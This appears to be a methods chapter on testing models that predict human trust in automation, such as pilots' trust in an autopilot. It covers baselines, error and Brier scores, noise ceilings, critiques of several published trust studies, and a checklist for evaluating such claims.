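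The helicopter standard shows why it is useful to make predictions that can be proved wrong. Its numerical criteria predict how pilots will rate an aircraft. Blanken and colleagues compared these predictions with pilots' ratings of ten helicopters in a hovering turn, and for nine of the ten the criteria predicted worse handling than pilots reported. One criterion, a measure of how quickly the aircraft can follow the pedals, required at least 2.0 radians per second for a good rating. After analysis and new test flights with three pilots, they proposed lowering this minimum to about 0.5. They used those flights and the earlier ratings to set the new limit, so it still needs to be tested on other helicopters.

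## Scoring the predictions, including for new people and tasks

After the experiment, the researcher compares the registered predictions with what the pilots said and did. The more the test differs from the data used to fit the model, the more impressive a close match is.

| Test | Example | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Later trials by the same person | Fit the model to a pilot's first day and predict her second | How she reacts from day to day |
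| A new person | Fit it to 23 pilots and predict the 24th | How much people differ |
| A new task | Fit it to landings and predict trust during takeoff | How far trust in one task carries over to another |
| A new system | Fit it to one autopilot and predict trust in another company's | Which parameters belong to the pilot and which to the machine |

Williams et al. and Xu tested their models on later trials by the same people. Guo and Yang tested theirs on new people, but the model still received regular trust ratings from each of them. This test is fair if the real system will also collect occasional ratings, but it doesn't show how well the model predicts the trust of someone who has never given a rating. A researcher should therefore report how many ratings the model received and how old the latest one was.

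### Scores and simple rivals

The easiest score to understand is the average error, which is how many points the predictions missed by on average, ignoring direction. It means little until we compare it with the error of a forecast that needs no model, such as the pilot's average rating on earlier landings or the persistence forecast, which repeats her latest rating.

Suppose a pilot's earlier ratings average 70 out of 100 and her latest is 80. She then rates her trust after five more landings. The model receives the result of each landing before it predicts the rating.

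| Landing | Her rating | Average rating | Persistence | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 82 | 70 | 80 | 76 |
| Good | 84 | 70 | 82 | 78 |
| Failed | 66 | 70 | 84 | 74 |
| Good | 68 | 70 | 66 | 74 |
| Good | 72 | 70 | 68 | 77 |
| Average error | | 6.8 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

The model predicts trust more accurately than the average rating does, but less accurately than persistence, which repeats the last rating. A paper that compared the model only with the average would report a success without showing that this simpler method does better.

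The model is still more accurate after the failed landing, where it misses by 8 points and persistence misses by 18. Root-mean-square error gives large misses more weight, and by that measure the model has the lower error, 6.3 against 8.4. Either score is reasonable, but the researcher has to choose one before seeing the results. Reporting the error after failures separately also helps, because persistence never predicts a change.

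A model should also estimate the uncertainty in its predictions. If it gives a 90% range for each rating, about 90% of the ratings should fall within their ranges. With 50 independent predictions, a share from about 82% to 98% is consistent with that. The researcher also has to report the width of the ranges, since a range from 0 to 100 contains every possible rating and is therefore uninformative.

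Takeovers need a different score, because the model predicts a probability and the pilot either takes over or doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a takeover is 1 and no takeover is 0. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

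Suppose the true chance of a takeover is 30%. A forecast of 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, while a forecast of 0% scores 0.30, which is worse. If we used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, the 30% forecast would score 0.42 and the 0% forecast would score 0.30, so the score would favor a model that always predicts a 0% chance of takeover. The simple baseline here is a forecast that always gives the pilot's usual takeover rate.

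### The limit set by noise

Even a perfect model of trust can't predict the random part of a rating. If ratings have a reliability of 0.80, a model that knew everyone's true trust should correlate with them at

√0.80 ≈ 0.89

On a 100-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 20, the noise has a standard deviation of about 8.9 points. A perfect model would therefore be off by about 7 points on average.

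Persistence has a larger error because it uses one noisy rating to predict another. If trust hasn't changed, their difference has a standard deviation of 12.6 points. Using the average of the last five ratings as the prediction reduces that to 9.8, so during steady cruise this average is a harder baseline to beat than persistence.

A model can exceed the ceiling by luck in a small sample, or because the noise in successive ratings is correlated. A pilot who remembers her last answer and adjusts it slightly will repeat much of the same noise, and a model that has seen that answer can predict that noise. This could explain errors as small as those in the five-landing example. The model would still predict her ratings well, but its predictions would be weaker evidence about her trust.

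Averaging ratings raises the ceiling on the correlation that predictions can reach. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* compared its estimates with ratings averaged in sets of three. If single ratings had a reliability of 0.80 and independent noise, averages of three would have a reliability of 0.92 and a ceiling of 0.96. A correlation with averaged ratings therefore isn't comparable to one with single ratings. The same analysis excluded a participant who gave the same answer on every trial. A persistence forecast would have predicted that person's ratings perfectly, which is a good reason to report exclusions.

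Correlations can also mislead when a researcher pools ratings from different people. Suppose one pilot's ratings stay around 80 and another's around 30. If a model always predicts each pilot's average, its predictions will correlate very well with the pooled ratings but miss every change in a pilot's trust. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) deals with a similar problem by subtracting each participant's average trust from their ratings. It then tests whether the same person delegates more on tasks where their trust is above their own average. A researcher can subtract each person's averages from the predicted and actual ratings in the same way before correlating them.

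### How factors can set the starting point

A new pilot has no ratings for a model to learn from. A researcher can instead measure a few factors from the lists before the pilot flies and use them to set the model's starting parameters.

Suppose earlier pilots' starting trust averages 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.15, and correlates at 0.4 with their experience of other autopilots. If the new pilot's experience is one standard deviation above average, the best guess for her starting trust is 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.66. In a Beta model where α and β add up to 10, her starting values are α = 6.6 and β = 3.4, instead of the 6 and 4 used for a pilot with average experience.

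The advantage fades as she gains experience. If each landing adds 1 to α or β, the gap between predictions from the two starting points shrinks from 0.06 to 0.012 after 40 landings. A factor that predicted her gains (how strongly she reacts to successes and failures) would matter for longer.

Researchers can estimate the weight of such a factor from people's first answers. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) sets out a regression that uses a questionnaire about trust in automation to predict 240 participants' first estimates of an AI system's accuracy on three tasks, before they get any feedback. The regression controls for the task and its position in the session.

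A starting trust value can go out of date quickly. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for tracking trust in AI systems, follows one participant through a legal task. A questionnaire put the participant's starting trust at 0.658, but by the fourth step the participant's own rating had raised it to 0.876. To show that the questionnaire helps, a researcher would have to compare early predictions made with and without it for new people.

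### Predicting a person's pattern of trust

In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) used a survey completed before a session to try to predict how a person's trust would change throughout it.

Their 130 participants did 100 trials of a drone surveillance task much like the one in Guo and Yang's data, and rated their trust after each one. This time the threat detector was right on only 62% to 70% of trials, depending on the group. The survey had covered 28 characteristics, including personality, mood, culture and expectations of automation.

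Chung and Yang fitted a Beta model to each person, sorted people using the earlier study's method, and found the same three types. The trust values in the table are geometric means.

| Type | People | Typical trust | Model's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 0.57 | 0.057 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.12 | 0.064 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.38 | 0.243 |

Seven characteristics differed between the types. Disbelievers scored higher on neuroticism and lower on two measures of how well they expected automation to work. Oscillators scored higher on extraversion, positive mood, intellect (having wide interests and imagination) and "masculinity", a cultural scale about gender roles. General propensity to trust did not differ significantly between the types.

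With 28 comparisons, chance alone would produce one or two significant results. Seven is a lot more than that, so some of the differences are probably real, although we can't tell which.

Chung and Yang then used the seven characteristics to build a decision tree, a series of questions that sorts each person into a type. The tree was 70.0% accurate. Calling everyone a Bayesian decision maker, without using the survey, would also be 70.0% accurate, since 91 of the 130 people were of that type.

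The tree did identify 88% of the disbelievers and all the oscillators, while the simple guess identifies none of either. This could help a researcher who wants to find unusual people and can tolerate false alarms.

But these figures may not come from new people. The paper describes a test on a random fifth of the participants, or 26 people, and no number of correct predictions out of 26 gives 70.0%. Correctly classifying 91 of all 130 participants does, and identifying 22 of the 25 disbelievers gives exactly 88%. So the results probably cover all the participants, including those used to build the tree. If so, the tree mislabelled 36 Bayesian decision makers, which equals the total number of disbelievers and oscillators it correctly identified.

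Even if the 26 people were properly held out, information about them had already influenced the model, because Chung and Yang chose the seven characteristics by comparing all 130 participants. To avoid this, they would need to choose the characteristics from the training group alone or test the finished tree on new volunteers. For now, the study more strongly supports the claim that the types differ on average than the claim that a survey can identify a person's type.

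Knowing someone's type also doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of her ratings. To test whether it helps, a researcher could start each new person with the average parameters for her predicted type, then check whether the first ten predictions are more accurate than those from a model that starts everyone with the same parameters.

The study also shows why 90% ranges need checking. With the average starting parameters for Bayesian decision makers, the Beta curve has a standard deviation of about 0.025, less than half the model's typical error for them. If those averages describe a typical participant, the model's 90% ranges would contain only about half the ratings. This is only a rough check, because a few people with very large parameters may have distorted the averages. An overall figure could also hide poor ranges for the oscillators, since ranges that contained every rating from the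 other 116 people and none from the 14 oscillators would still contain 89% of all ratings.

### Carrying trust from one task to another

A pilot who has watched an autopilot land well may trust it more to take off, but probably not to do an unrelated task such as loading baggage. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, studied this kind of transfer with 32 people and two machines. A real household robot picked up objects and moved around a room, and a self-driving car in virtual reality parked and drove through junctions. Each machine had 12 tasks.

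Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the machine to do three of the tasks. They then watched it either succeed at two other tasks or fail at both, and rated the three again. Trust changed most for tasks in the same category as the ones they had watched, but it also changed somewhat for tasks in the other category. Trust seems to transfer more readily to easier tasks. After people watched the car succeed, their trust in it for an easier task differed from their trust in it for the watched task by an average of 1.25 points, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task.

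A general trust questionnaire missed much of this variation. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as the ones people had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks from the other category.

Soh and colleagues then built models that place each task at a point in space, based on the words in its description. In one version, an event's influence on trust in another task depends on how similar the two tasks are:

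similarity = e^(−distance²)

Two tasks 0.5 units apart have a similarity of 0.78, so success at one raises trust in the other considerably. At 2 units apart, the similarity drops to 0.02, and success at one task barely changes trust in the other. The model learns how to arrange the tasks from the ratings. The hybrid version, which performs best overall, adds a small neural network that corrects the size of each update.

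The researchers tested the models on new people by holding out about three participants at a time, and on new tasks by holding out one task at a time. The table gives average errors on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | New people, household | New people, driving | New task, household | New task, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant trust | 0.249 | 0.266 | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| Linear rule that ignores the task | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |
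| Hybrid | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.156 | 0.163 |

For new tasks, the hybrid's error was 20% smaller than the linear rule's in the household and 27% smaller in driving, which is good evidence that knowing the task helps. But the error is still about one step on the 7-point scale, which could easily be the difference between a pilot leaving the autopilot on and turning it off.

The new tasks were also similar to the ones the model had learned from. When the researchers held out picking up an apple, for example, the model had still learned from ratings about picking up a lemon. Holding out every picking task and predicting trust in them from the navigation tasks would be a much harder test. For new people, the researchers didn't compare the model with a useful baseline, the average rating that other participants gave the same task.

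The model's only information about tasks comes from words, so its predictions can be absurd. Given observations of the robot avoiding obstacles but failing to pick up a lemon, the model predicted sensible trust values of 0.86 for "Go to the table" and 0.61 for "Pick up a banana", but also 0.83 for "Navigate to the moon".

More recent work confirms that the task affects trust but does less to predict that effect. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 participants rated their trust in one AI agent, OpenClaw, for five tasks. Average trust was 3.10 for drafting an email and 3.85 to 3.95 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks. Participants agreed little on how to rank the tasks, with a Kendall's W of 0.20 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Adjusting everyone's predicted trust by the same amount for each task would therefore miss much of the difference between people. *Estimating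 Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) predicts people's trust-related preferences from their behaviour around a robot, but leaves a wider range of tasks for later work.

Predicting trust in a new system remains largely untested. Soh and colleagues ran the household and driving experiments separately and didn't use results from one to predict the other. They ask whether trust would transfer to a new but similar robot, a question an airline also faces when it replaces an autopilot.

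### Can simulated people replace real ones?

Testing all this on people is slow and expensive, so some researchers want to use simulated participants. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) discusses "human digital twins", here language models that play a human team member. A researcher can give the twins different personalities, run many scenarios quickly and control conditions that are hard to control with people.

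To stand in for people in a trust experiment, the twins would have to differ from each other as people do, lose and regain trust at human rates, and sometimes rely on a machine they say they distrust. Nguyen and colleagues point out that many twins represent time only as an order of events, so they may not distinguish a ten-second delay from a ten-minute one. Twins may also answer a repeated question more consistently than people do, which would make a model look more accurate than it would be with real pilots.

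*A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) compared language models' judgements with those of about 1,000 people. The two sets of judgements had a broadly similar structure but differed in how extreme and consistent they were. The study was about trusting other people, so it doesn't show how well a language model would imitate a pilot's trust in an autopilot.

An agent-based model is a more traditional kind of simulation, in which many simulated individuals follow fixed rules. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, from March 2026, simulates five people and five robots working together for about 33 hours and repeats each scenario 50 times. Surprisingly, the least reliable robots ended up with the most trust.

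| Scenario | Robot reliability | Starting trust | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38 |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 59 |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61 |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 63 |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73 |

The paper treats this as a warning that people may keep trusting unreliable robots, but those robots also started with the most trust, and the final order mostly matches the starting one. Trust in them rose by only 3 points, compared with 18 for the most reliable robots. In the paper's test that varied only reliability, more reliable robots earned more trust.

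The rise in trust is still odd, because only a third of tasks succeeded. The simulation made each failure count 1.5 times as much as a success, yet total losses of trust averaged only 0.31 times total gains. The paper attributes this partly to failures being rare, but that can't be the whole explanation, because gains were still almost twice as large as losses when the robots' reliability was 30%. Something else in the simulation's rules, perhaps the robots' messages, must have been raising trust.

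The paper checked its simulation against eight correlations attributed to the 2021 meta-analysis, including the disputed 0.60 for robot performance. Four of the eight simulated correlations fell within the published ranges. The paper gives the size of the meta-analysis as 69 studies in one place and 142 in another. It calls the framework "empirically-validated", but it did not compare the simulation with any real person's trust over time, and it acknowledges that it can't fully validate the shape of its trust curves.

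Matching a correlation is a weak test of a dynamic model. Suppose trust recovers from a failure in ten minutes in one simulation and ten hours in another. If people trust more reliable robots more in both, both could produce a correlation of 0.60 between reliability and trust, but they would make very different predictions about a pilot's trust at the next landing.

Simulation is better suited to checking methods. A researcher planning the landing experiment could invent 24 pilots who each lose exactly 20 points after a failure, add realistic noise, and see whether the fitting method recovers the 20. If the estimates range from 5 to 35, the experiment needs more landings or a simpler model. The researcher can also check that the code follows the formula and that the chosen score picks the model that generated the data. The simulation can't show that real pilots lose 20 points, because the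 researcher chose that number.

### A checklist for claims that a model predicts trust

Failing the second or fifth question is enough to reject most claims, however well the model does on the others.

1. What does the model predict: a rating, a belief about success, a takeover or a type of person? A good score on one is not evidence about the others.
2. Did the researchers keep the test data out of every step, including the choice of predictors and the sorting of people into types?
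3. Did they test the model on later trials, new people, new tasks or a new system? If the tasks were new, how closely did they resemble the old ones?
4. How many ratings did the model receive from each test person, and how recent was the last one?
5. Does it beat the persistence forecast and the average rating? If it predicts types, does it beat always guessing the commonest one?
6. What is the average error in points on the scale, and how large is it after failures and for the worst-predicted people?
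7. Do its 90% ranges contain about 90% of outcomes, including for people whose trust swings widely, and are they narrow enough to be useful?
8. If it predicts takeovers, does it have a better Brier score than a forecast of each person's usual rate?
9. How reliable are the ratings, and is the reported accuracy above the ceiling this sets? If so, why?
10. Whom did the researchers exclude, and would those people have been unusually easy or hard to predict?
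11. Did the test use real people's trust over time, or only simulated people and published averages?
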